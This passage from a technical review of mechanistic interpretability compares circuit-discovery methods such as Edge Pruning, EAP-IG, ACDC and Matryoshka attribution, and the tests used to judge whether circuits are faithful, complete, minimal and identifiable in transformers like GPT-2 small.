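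For comparison, choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning has an advantage here because its training directly reduces this divergence, although the test used separate examples. The gap was much smaller on two simpler tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the correct circuits in two transformers compiled from known programs.

Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because it stores every contribution to the residual stream, whereas a model normally keeps only the running total. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to run it on CodeLlama-13B. The full model correctly evaluated expressions such as "(not False) and True" 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a circuit containing 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges.

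Sun treats the full list of edge scores as the circuit instead of choosing a cut-off. This "soft circuit" keeps the difference between an edge that barely matters and one that doesn't matter at all, but someone reading the circuit still has to decide which edges to look at.

### The same edge at different positions

The methods described so far usually give each edge one score for the whole input. An edge between two heads might be essential at the second mention of "John" and useless everywhere else, but the circuit has to include it at every position or at none.

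*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that follow from adding up an edge's scores across positions. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero and it may drop out of the circuit. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured the first error in GPT-2 small by ranking edges in two ways, one of which prevented scores from cancelling. About 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges differed between the two rankings, compared with about 4 per cent when they used the same ranking method on different samples of data.

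Their solution gives each component a separate node at every position, which makes the graph much larger. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small become roughly 455,000. Haklay and colleagues also add edges between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. To score one of these edges, they recalculate the head's output with a single key, value or query corrupted, and multiply the change by the gradient, as in EAP. The number of edges between positions grows with the square of the input length.

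Treating positions separately is useful only if each position plays the same role in every example. When sentences differ in length, Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. An AI model can write and apply the labels. Its labels worked about as well as human ones when it was also told which tokens most influenced the model being studied.

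The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. However, the spans must appear in the same order in every example, which would be hard to arrange for photographs, where a zebra can stand anywhere.

### How the methods rank

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares search methods on four language models and four kinds of task. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. For each size, the benchmark calculates the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers, where 1 is an exact match.

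It then summarises the results with two scores. CPR is the average share recovered across the sizes, so higher is better. CMD is that share's average distance from 1 in either direction, so lower is better. The next table gives CMD for the three cases where the team could run every method. "Names" is the Mary and John task.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
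|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Scoring nodes with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best overall. Surprisingly, patching every edge, which EAP-IG only approximates, did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of cutting each edge alone may not predict the effect of cutting many together, as in the made-up network.

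The benchmark includes one model trained to use a known circuit, so the correct edges are known. A score of 1 means that every correct edge ranks above every incorrect one, and guessing gives about 0.5. The version of EAP-IG that averages over activations scored 0.81, while patching every edge scored 0.28.

Node-level methods did poorly throughout, partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so selecting nodes reaches the size limit much faster than selecting edges. The result is good evidence that choosing edges gives smaller circuits, but weaker evidence that edges explain more, because the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can understand the circuits.

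Three teams entered the circuit-finding track of a 2025 competition based on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team reached a CPR of 2.43 on the GPT-2 names task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, by averaging the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. Another team removed edges that helped the model on one sample of examples but hurt it on another. This team got very good CMD scores in most cases, but a poor one on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B (0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG).

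*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) currently leads the official leaderboard. Its edge-level version has an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. The method learns a score for each edge. Each training step picks a new circuit size at random and adjusts the scores so that the top-ranked edges preserve the behaviour. One training run therefore gives a ranking that works for circuits of any size.

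A circuit that exactly matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. In the made-up network, cutting *u* → *w* raises *y* from 3 to 5, so that circuit recovers 167 per cent of the original output. Leaving out this edge, which the full network uses, improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. Arora and colleagues themselves list this as a flaw of CPR. Another is that small circuits hardly affect the average, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly everything.

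In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters with circuits made of heads, MLP blocks and the input. They compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. When they added up 1 − CMD across the twelve, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution still had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, and it also recovered more of the behaviour with small circuits.

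Other choices can also change how the methods rank. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC and EAP-IG on a family of language models. When both methods kept the same number of edges, ACDC's circuits retained 79 to 99 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, while EAP-IG's retained only 2 to 15 per cent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC. ACDC may therefore be worth the computation it requires when the aim is a very small circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for running these methods together, warns that changing what replaces the missing edges can reverse the ranking of methods.

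### Backups

JuntaLearner addresses self-repair, which can distort the results of any method that scores parts of a network one at a time. In GPT-2 small, the main heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they also held varying sets of later heads at their original values to keep those heads from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

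Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to try. It patches large sets first, because they are more likely to include both a head and its backup, then smaller ones to find which members matter. On average it did about as well as patching every head separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for separate patching, but it was slower than separate patching on the two smaller models.

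Starting with large sets improved the results on all three models. Holding later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama, but on Qwen3-1.7B it made the circuits more specific to their task and worse on the other measures. The team suspects that Qwen3 has many backup heads that serve several purposes, but hasn't tested this.

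## When is a proposed circuit faithful to the model?

A circuit can give the right answer without working the way the model does. For example, the small network used above to explain edge patching computes *u* = *a*, *v* = 2*u*, *w* = −2*u* and *y* = 3*a* + *v* + *w*, where *a* is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The edge *a* → *y* alone gives the full network's output of 3, but it leaves out *u*, *v* and *w*. A researcher who presents that edge as the circuit could be claiming that it gives the right output, that it computes the output the same way the network does, or that a human account of what its parts do is correct. These claims need different evidence, and most published scores measure only whether the output is right.

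### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues developed their three tests on the Mary and John task. They measured performance as the model's raw score for the right name minus that for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The circuit has 26 attention heads, each included only at particular positions in the sentence. These pairs of head and position make up 1.1 per cent of all the pairs in the model.

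Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their average values. The difference between the two names' logits fell by 0.46, leaving the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one of them. A circuit containing one route would be perfectly faithful. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. If they remove the route that the circuit contains, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still answers correctly by the other route. For a set of removed parts *K*, the incompleteness score is

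|*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

where *F* is average performance. The score should be small for every possible *K* within the circuit. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, the team could test only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small scores. But when the team built up sets one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original preference for the right name.

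Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter. In a circuit with two interchangeable routes, removing a head from one route changes nothing until the other route is also removed. The test therefore checks whether removing the head matters once some set of other parts has been removed. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though removing some of them changed performance by only about 1 per cent.

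Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it at least as faithful as the larger circuit, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Whether a search finds both of two interchangeable parts depends partly on the direction of patching. Suppose a node receives two signals that are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. It might need both signals (AND), need either one (OR), or add them:

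| Node | Corrupt one signal in the clean run | Restore one signal in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Sum | Output falls from 2 to 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Corrupting signals one at a time misses the inputs to an OR node, and restoring them one at a time misses the inputs to an AND node. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining the two directions. Doing so made circuits found with EAP much more faithful, but had little effect on the faithfulness of those found with ACDC or Edge Pruning. One input to an OR node is enough to preserve the output, so finding the other doesn't raise the faithfulness score.

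### Scores above 1

Even a model that has lost all the relevant information may favour one answer. Later studies usually subtract this starting level, which they measure by giving every edge its corrupted value:

score = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the measure of performance. If the margin in favor of the right name is 4 for the full model, 3.4 for the proposed circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the score is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8.

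The score has no upper limit because models contain parts that reduce their preference for the right answer. Leaving out the negative heads in GPT-2 small, for example, can make a circuit favour the right name more strongly than the model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles temporarily ambiguous sentences. That circuit is much further from the model than one that scores 0.8. Its score approached 1 slowly and unevenly as the researchers added more features.

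The score can also be erratic when the model performs about equally well on the clean and corrupted inputs, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing, where performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

| Question | Model | Model, corrupted question | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
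|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2 the model did better with the corrupted question than with the original, so the circuit scores above 1 by doing worse than the model. Wu and Barez therefore propose a score that stays between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike:

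bounded score = 1 − min( |*m*(model) − *m*(circuit)| / |*m*(model) − *m*(empty)|, 1 )

This score is easier to average over many questions, but it still depends on the same denominator. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although the first misses the model's performance by 0.14 and the second by 1.09.

Researchers also have to decide what score is good enough. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, looked for the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80 per cent of performance, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) required 85 per cent. *The Validation Gap* (2025) used a much narrower target, starting its search with 100 edges and adding 20 at a time until the score was between 99 and 101 per cent.

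The choice of faithfulness threshold can change a study's conclusion about which model has the simpler circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, using the names task. At 70 per cent faithfulness, the ordinary model needed fewer edges, and at 85 per cent the two tied. At 95 per cent, the ordinary model needed 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

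### Edge-level and source-level scores

Researchers can test a list of edges in two ways. In edge-level scoring, only the listed edges carry clean values. In source-level scoring, a node with at least one listed outgoing edge can send its clean output to every receiver.

In the small network, suppose a circuit contains every edge except *u* → *w*. Edge-level scoring then amounts to patching that one edge, which gives an output of 5. The empty circuit gives 0 and the full network gives 3, so the score is 5/3, or 1.67. In source-level scoring, *u* also sends its clean value to *w* because the edge *u* → *v* is on the list. The output is then 3 and the score is a perfect 1, even though an edge is missing. Leaving out *u* → *v* instead gives the opposite error:

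| Edge left out | Edge-level output | Edge-level score | Source-level output | Source-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* → *w* | 5 | 1.67 | 3 | 1 |
| *u* → *v* | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Source-level scoring hides both errors because it restores the missing edge. It tests whether the circuit includes the right sending nodes, so it can't support a claim that a particular list of edges is sufficient.

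*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared source-level scoring, which keeps all the outgoing connections of the selected components, with edge-level scoring, which keeps only the selected edges. The researchers tested five Pythia language models that had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, using the edges that ACDC had selected under every condition they tried. Accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. They note that most circuit studies score at source level, so a high published score may be weak evidence for the arrows in the diagram.

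### The effect of the ablation method

The faithfulness score of a given circuit depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the GPT-2 names circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

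Wang and colleagues had drawn connections, or edges, between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100 per cent with the heads restricted to their stated positions, the closest match to the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when missing values were replaced with ones from another sentence rather than with averages, and when ablation covered every position. Miller and colleagues argue that the original team might have included different edges if it had seen scores far from 100 per cent.

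A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the model's score for the right name is higher than its score for the wrong name by 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average 187.5. Wang and colleagues compared averages, and calculating percentages first gave their circuit substantially higher scores.

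Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested with them only has to choose the right name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit also has to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

This explains why ACDC did poorly on the tiny compiled transformers when it used values from corrupted inputs. In one of these models, an edge carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros removes information the program needs. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the edges required under the same kind of ablation that the search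 used. ACDC and two other methods then recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

Researchers can also start from the corrupted run and restore clean values inside the circuit, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. The restored values can then affect the output through edges outside the circuit. In the small network, restoring only the edge *u* → *v* makes *v* equal to 2, which raises the output to 2 through *v* → *y*, an edge the researcher never selected. Starting with the clean input and corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

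Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should test edges by ablating edges, and should respect token positions if the circuit specifies them. They don't think there is a single correct replacement value, so researchers need to report the method behind each faithfulness score.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87 per cent is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into three statistical tests:

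- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs. The team allowed a range of 40 to 60 per cent.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

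Two of the six circuits tested came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both gave the results expected of an ideal circuit. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The names circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

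The team could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the names circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit mattered, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections aren't.

The same study also gives good evidence that these circuits are far from arbitrary, since both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. The strict tests are hard for any approximation to pass because even a small but consistent difference from the model counts as a failure. However, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if researchers fail to find a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss one.

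Removing the circuit was a poor test on its own. In both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit with corrupted values disrupted performance more than replacing the whole model. The small network shows one way this can happen. Corrupting everything gives an output of 0, but corrupting only *a* → *y* and *u* → *v* leaves *w* to push the output to −2, away from the answer. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted values.

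Barez and colleagues similarly write that, across the wider literature, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

### Circuits that fail on particular inputs

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Miller and colleagues found that on some sentences the names circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the model's preference. These values are so large partly because they come from dividing by a very small preference, but the circuit also differed from the model on many ordinary sentences.

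*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested each of three published circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs to find the inputs where it matched the model worst. The paper measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the model's, where 0 means no difference.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
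| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The sentences on which the names circuit performed worst often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The year circuit was more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

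These divergences are high partly because of how the researchers paired the inputs. In the original task, the corrupted sentence differed only in its names. Here it could also have a different place and object, so everything outside the circuit carried information about the wrong scene. A circuit for choosing between two names isn't meant to account for the place or object. The pattern of failures is therefore more informative than the average divergences, because it can indicate where the circuit may be missing parts.

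Another test is whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked how often circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. With averages as replacement values, the original names circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. Circuits found with ACDC and Edge Pruning reproduced 11.8 and 11.4 per cent, and the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 41.7 per cent. All four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the questions it got right.

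This test has only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the correct name. These circuits therefore give the right answer on most of the sentences that the model gets wrong. This mismatch barely affects the average score because GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes, 225 in one set of 26,000 sentences.

Errors tend to occur where the model is highly uncertain, so a small disturbance could easily change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally uncertain. The gap in agreement shrank in several other tasks but remained for every names circuit they tested. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

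Adding attention heads at 63 positions to the original circuit worked much better. The team chose these heads to recover the model's errors without losing correct answers. On new sentences, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the added heads changed where the name-copying heads attended, which turned the circuit's correct answer "Sara" into the model's wrong answer "Courtney". The added heads were part of how the model chose a name, although the circuit could do the task without them.

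### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for a whole task may not explain why a model gave a particular answer, so Wu and Barez look for "query circuits", each covering a single prompt. With only one prompt, they can't reduce the noise in edge scores by averaging over many. For the names task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found from individual sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a task-wide circuit of the same size recovered about 65 per cent.

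To solve this, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each exam question and used EAP-IG to rank the edges separately for the original and each paraphrase. This gave ten candidate circuits, and they kept the one with the highest bounded score on the original question. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the total, scored about 0.6 on average. When edges were ranked from the original question alone, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score.

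Choosing the best of ten circuits makes it easier to get a high score by luck, particularly because Wu and Barez used the same prompt for selection and testing. As one check, they took a sentence from the names task, compared 500-edge circuits for the original, its paraphrases and the whole task, and found 66 edges in all of them. As a second check, they looked for gender-related features in circuits for 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias. Switching off the features in the highest-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 on the model's raw scale, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring ones.

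The second result is the better evidence, because changing the model's behaviour is a different task from the one used to select the circuits. But the best circuits reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by only 0.06, from an initial 0.54.

### The model's own route

A circuit that matches the model on every input could still compute its outputs differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model whose computation the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that produced the same behaviour.

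Suppose a model computes *p* from the input, *q* from *p*, and the answer from *q*. In a replacement model built from transcoders, a feature that reads the input in the first layer can write the answer directly into the last layer, skipping *p* and *q*. Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal the difference, but an intervention would, because changing *p* alters the original model's answer, while in the replacement *p* either doesn't exist or has no effect on the answer. Completeness tests also intervene, by removing the same parts from the circuit and the model.

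Training a model to be easier to interpret doesn't guarantee that the circuits found in it are faithful. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned these models to isolate the parts needed for simple tasks. The resulting circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few easily interpreted connections between them. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't follow the model's true computations. Pruning selects for circuits that do the task with few parts, which may favour a shortcut over the route the full model takes.

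High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task either. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for that task.

### Testing the explanation

Even if we know the correct route through the model, we may not know what each part of that route does. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They supported this description with experiments on individual groups of attention heads, but acknowledged that they hadn't fully checked the heads that detect repetition.

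If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as Wang and colleagues propose, then repeating the correct name should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model chose the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7. The error rate was only 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated John's name instead, so the extra sentence alone wasn't responsible. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, but Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

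Causal scrubbing, described by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests this kind of explanation more systematically. It starts with a hypothesis about what information each part of the model contains and how the model combines it. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a value with one from any other input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent should preserve the model's behavior.

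Consider again the made-up zebra network, in which A detects stripes, B detects a horse outline and C combines them. An ordinary faithfulness test leaves A and B at the values they had for the zebra photograph. It would give the same result whatever A and B represented. Causal scrubbing replaces those values too:

| Node | Ordinary faithfulness test | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| A ("stripes") | Value from the zebra photograph | Value from another photograph with stripes, such as a tiger |
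| B ("horse outline") | Value from the zebra photograph | Value from another photograph with a horse outline, such as a brown horse |
| G (grass, outside the circuit) | Value from a corrupted photograph | Value from a random photograph |

If A detects stripes and B detects horse outlines, C should still recognise a zebra. If A responds only to black-and-white stripes, it will not respond to the tiger, and the zebra score will fall. In that case the circuit has the right nodes and edges, but the label "stripes" is too broad. Researchers repeat the replacements over many inputs and compare the model's average loss before and after. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a large increase in loss as a sign that the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong.

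*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a general theory of such tests, points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. Different routes through the network can also receive values from different photographs. For example, the edge A → C might carry a value from a photograph of a tiger, while A → scores, which is outside the circuit, carries one from a random photograph.

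Causal scrubbing takes a lot of compute because the number of routes grows exponentially in a branching network, and each route needs part of a separate run. Conmy and colleagues based ACDC on the same idea but test a much smaller class of hypotheses, those that specify which edges matter but not what they carry. They suggest searching with ACDC first, then examining the result with causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts introducing the method, applies it to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

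Causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary faithfulness test, but a wrong explanation can still pass if it is too narrow, because a narrower label allows fewer replacements. Suppose the hypothesis describes A as a detector of zebra stripes, when it actually responds to stripes of any kind. Researchers would then replace A's value on a zebra image only with its values on other zebra images, and the score would stay high.

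*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, therefore ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal methods and full causal abstraction as the strictest. In a causal abstraction test, researchers also swap in values that are different according to the explanation, and check that the output changes as predicted. If A detected only zebra stripes, swapping in its value from a tiger image should lower the zebra score. If the score doesn't fall, the label "zebra stripes" is too narrow.

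## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Two different circuits in the same network can pass the same demanding test. Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, which assumes that only one fits the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. If circuits aren't identifiable, two careful teams could study the same behaviour and publish incompatible explanations that both meet the field's standards.

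### Checking every subcircuit

Listing every possible circuit is feasible in a tiny network but not in a large one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subcircuit on its own, without the other neurons and edges, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

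They also tried to read each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A reading counted as valid if the gates assigned to earlier neurons always determined the value of the gate assigned to the next neuron. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings, an average of about 536 each.

A made-up network shows how one circuit can have two readings. An output above 0.5 counts as 1:

```
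h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b - 0.5)
y  = 3*h1 - 4*h2
```

| Inputs *a*, *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could read *h*₁ as an OR gate, on at 1 or more, and *h*₂ as an AND gate, on only at 1.5. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. We could also read *h*₁ as the AND gate, on only at 2, and *h*₂ as the OR gate, on at 0.5 or more. The two readings fit all four inputs equally well.

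An intervention can decide between the two readings. Take the input (1, 1) and give *h*₁ the value it has on (0, 0), which is 0. The output becomes −6, which counts as 0. We would expect this if *h*₁ is the OR gate. If *h*₁ were the AND gate, we would have switched AND off and left OR on, and the output would have been 1, so the second reading is wrong.

But interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues took two of the 56 formulas they had listed for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each formula's gates. A match was perfect if swapping the neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in the same small network, including some for each formula.

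Duplicated neurons are one way this can happen. Suppose the made-up network has two copies of *h*₁, each with half the original weight:

*y* = 1.5*h*₁ + 1.5*h*₁′ − 4*h*₂

If we swap the value of one gate at a time, *h*₁ alone, *h*₁′ alone and the two together each pass as the OR gate in every case. If we swap both gates at once, only *h*₁ and *h*₁′ together pass. For example, suppose the input is (0, 0) and we give *h*₁ and *h*₂ their values from (1, 0). OR is now on and AND is off, so the output should be 1, but it is 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. If we also swap *h*₁′, the output is 1, as expected.

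Swapping neuron values is also a poor way to test edges. When we set a neuron's value directly, we override its inputs, so two circuits with the same neurons but different incoming edges get the same score.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

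XOR has only four possible inputs, so a subcircuit can fairly easily get them all right by luck. Adding more test inputs helps only to a limited extent. In one XOR network trained without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs, while another did better on inputs far outside the usual range. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, though, far fewer than the layers of a language model.

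### Different samples, different circuits

In a large model, researchers have to search for a circuit using a sample of inputs, and the result can depend on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence for EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of every edge from gradients. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: choosing the right name, choosing a later year and matching a verb to its subject. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

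| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard similarity | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples of the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the original examples changed the circuits more than using new ones did. A likely reason is that a sample drawn with repeats contains only about 63 per cent of the original examples, so the search uses fewer distinct examples.

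Jaccard similarity also falls quickly when circuits are small. Two circuits of seven edges that share five of them score 5/9, or 0.56. Many of the circuits in this study were about that size. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the names circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. The study is good evidence that the search is unreliable at this size, but weaker evidence about circuits large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

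Some of the variation comes from the model itself, because an edge can matter much more for one sentence than for another. When the team measured edges in GPT-2 small by exact patching, an edge's effect typically varied between sentences by about half its average size. Approximation adds noise. The estimates from EAP, the simpler method on which EAP-IG builds, often varied by more than their average.

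The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For the later-year task in the same Llama model, the team ran seven versions of the search and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. The circuit from one version, which took the median of an edge's scores instead of their sum, had a similarity of only 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if it averages at least 0.8 when they redraw the examples. They also point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, because the searches might agree with more data or better estimates.

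### Different circuits with the same function

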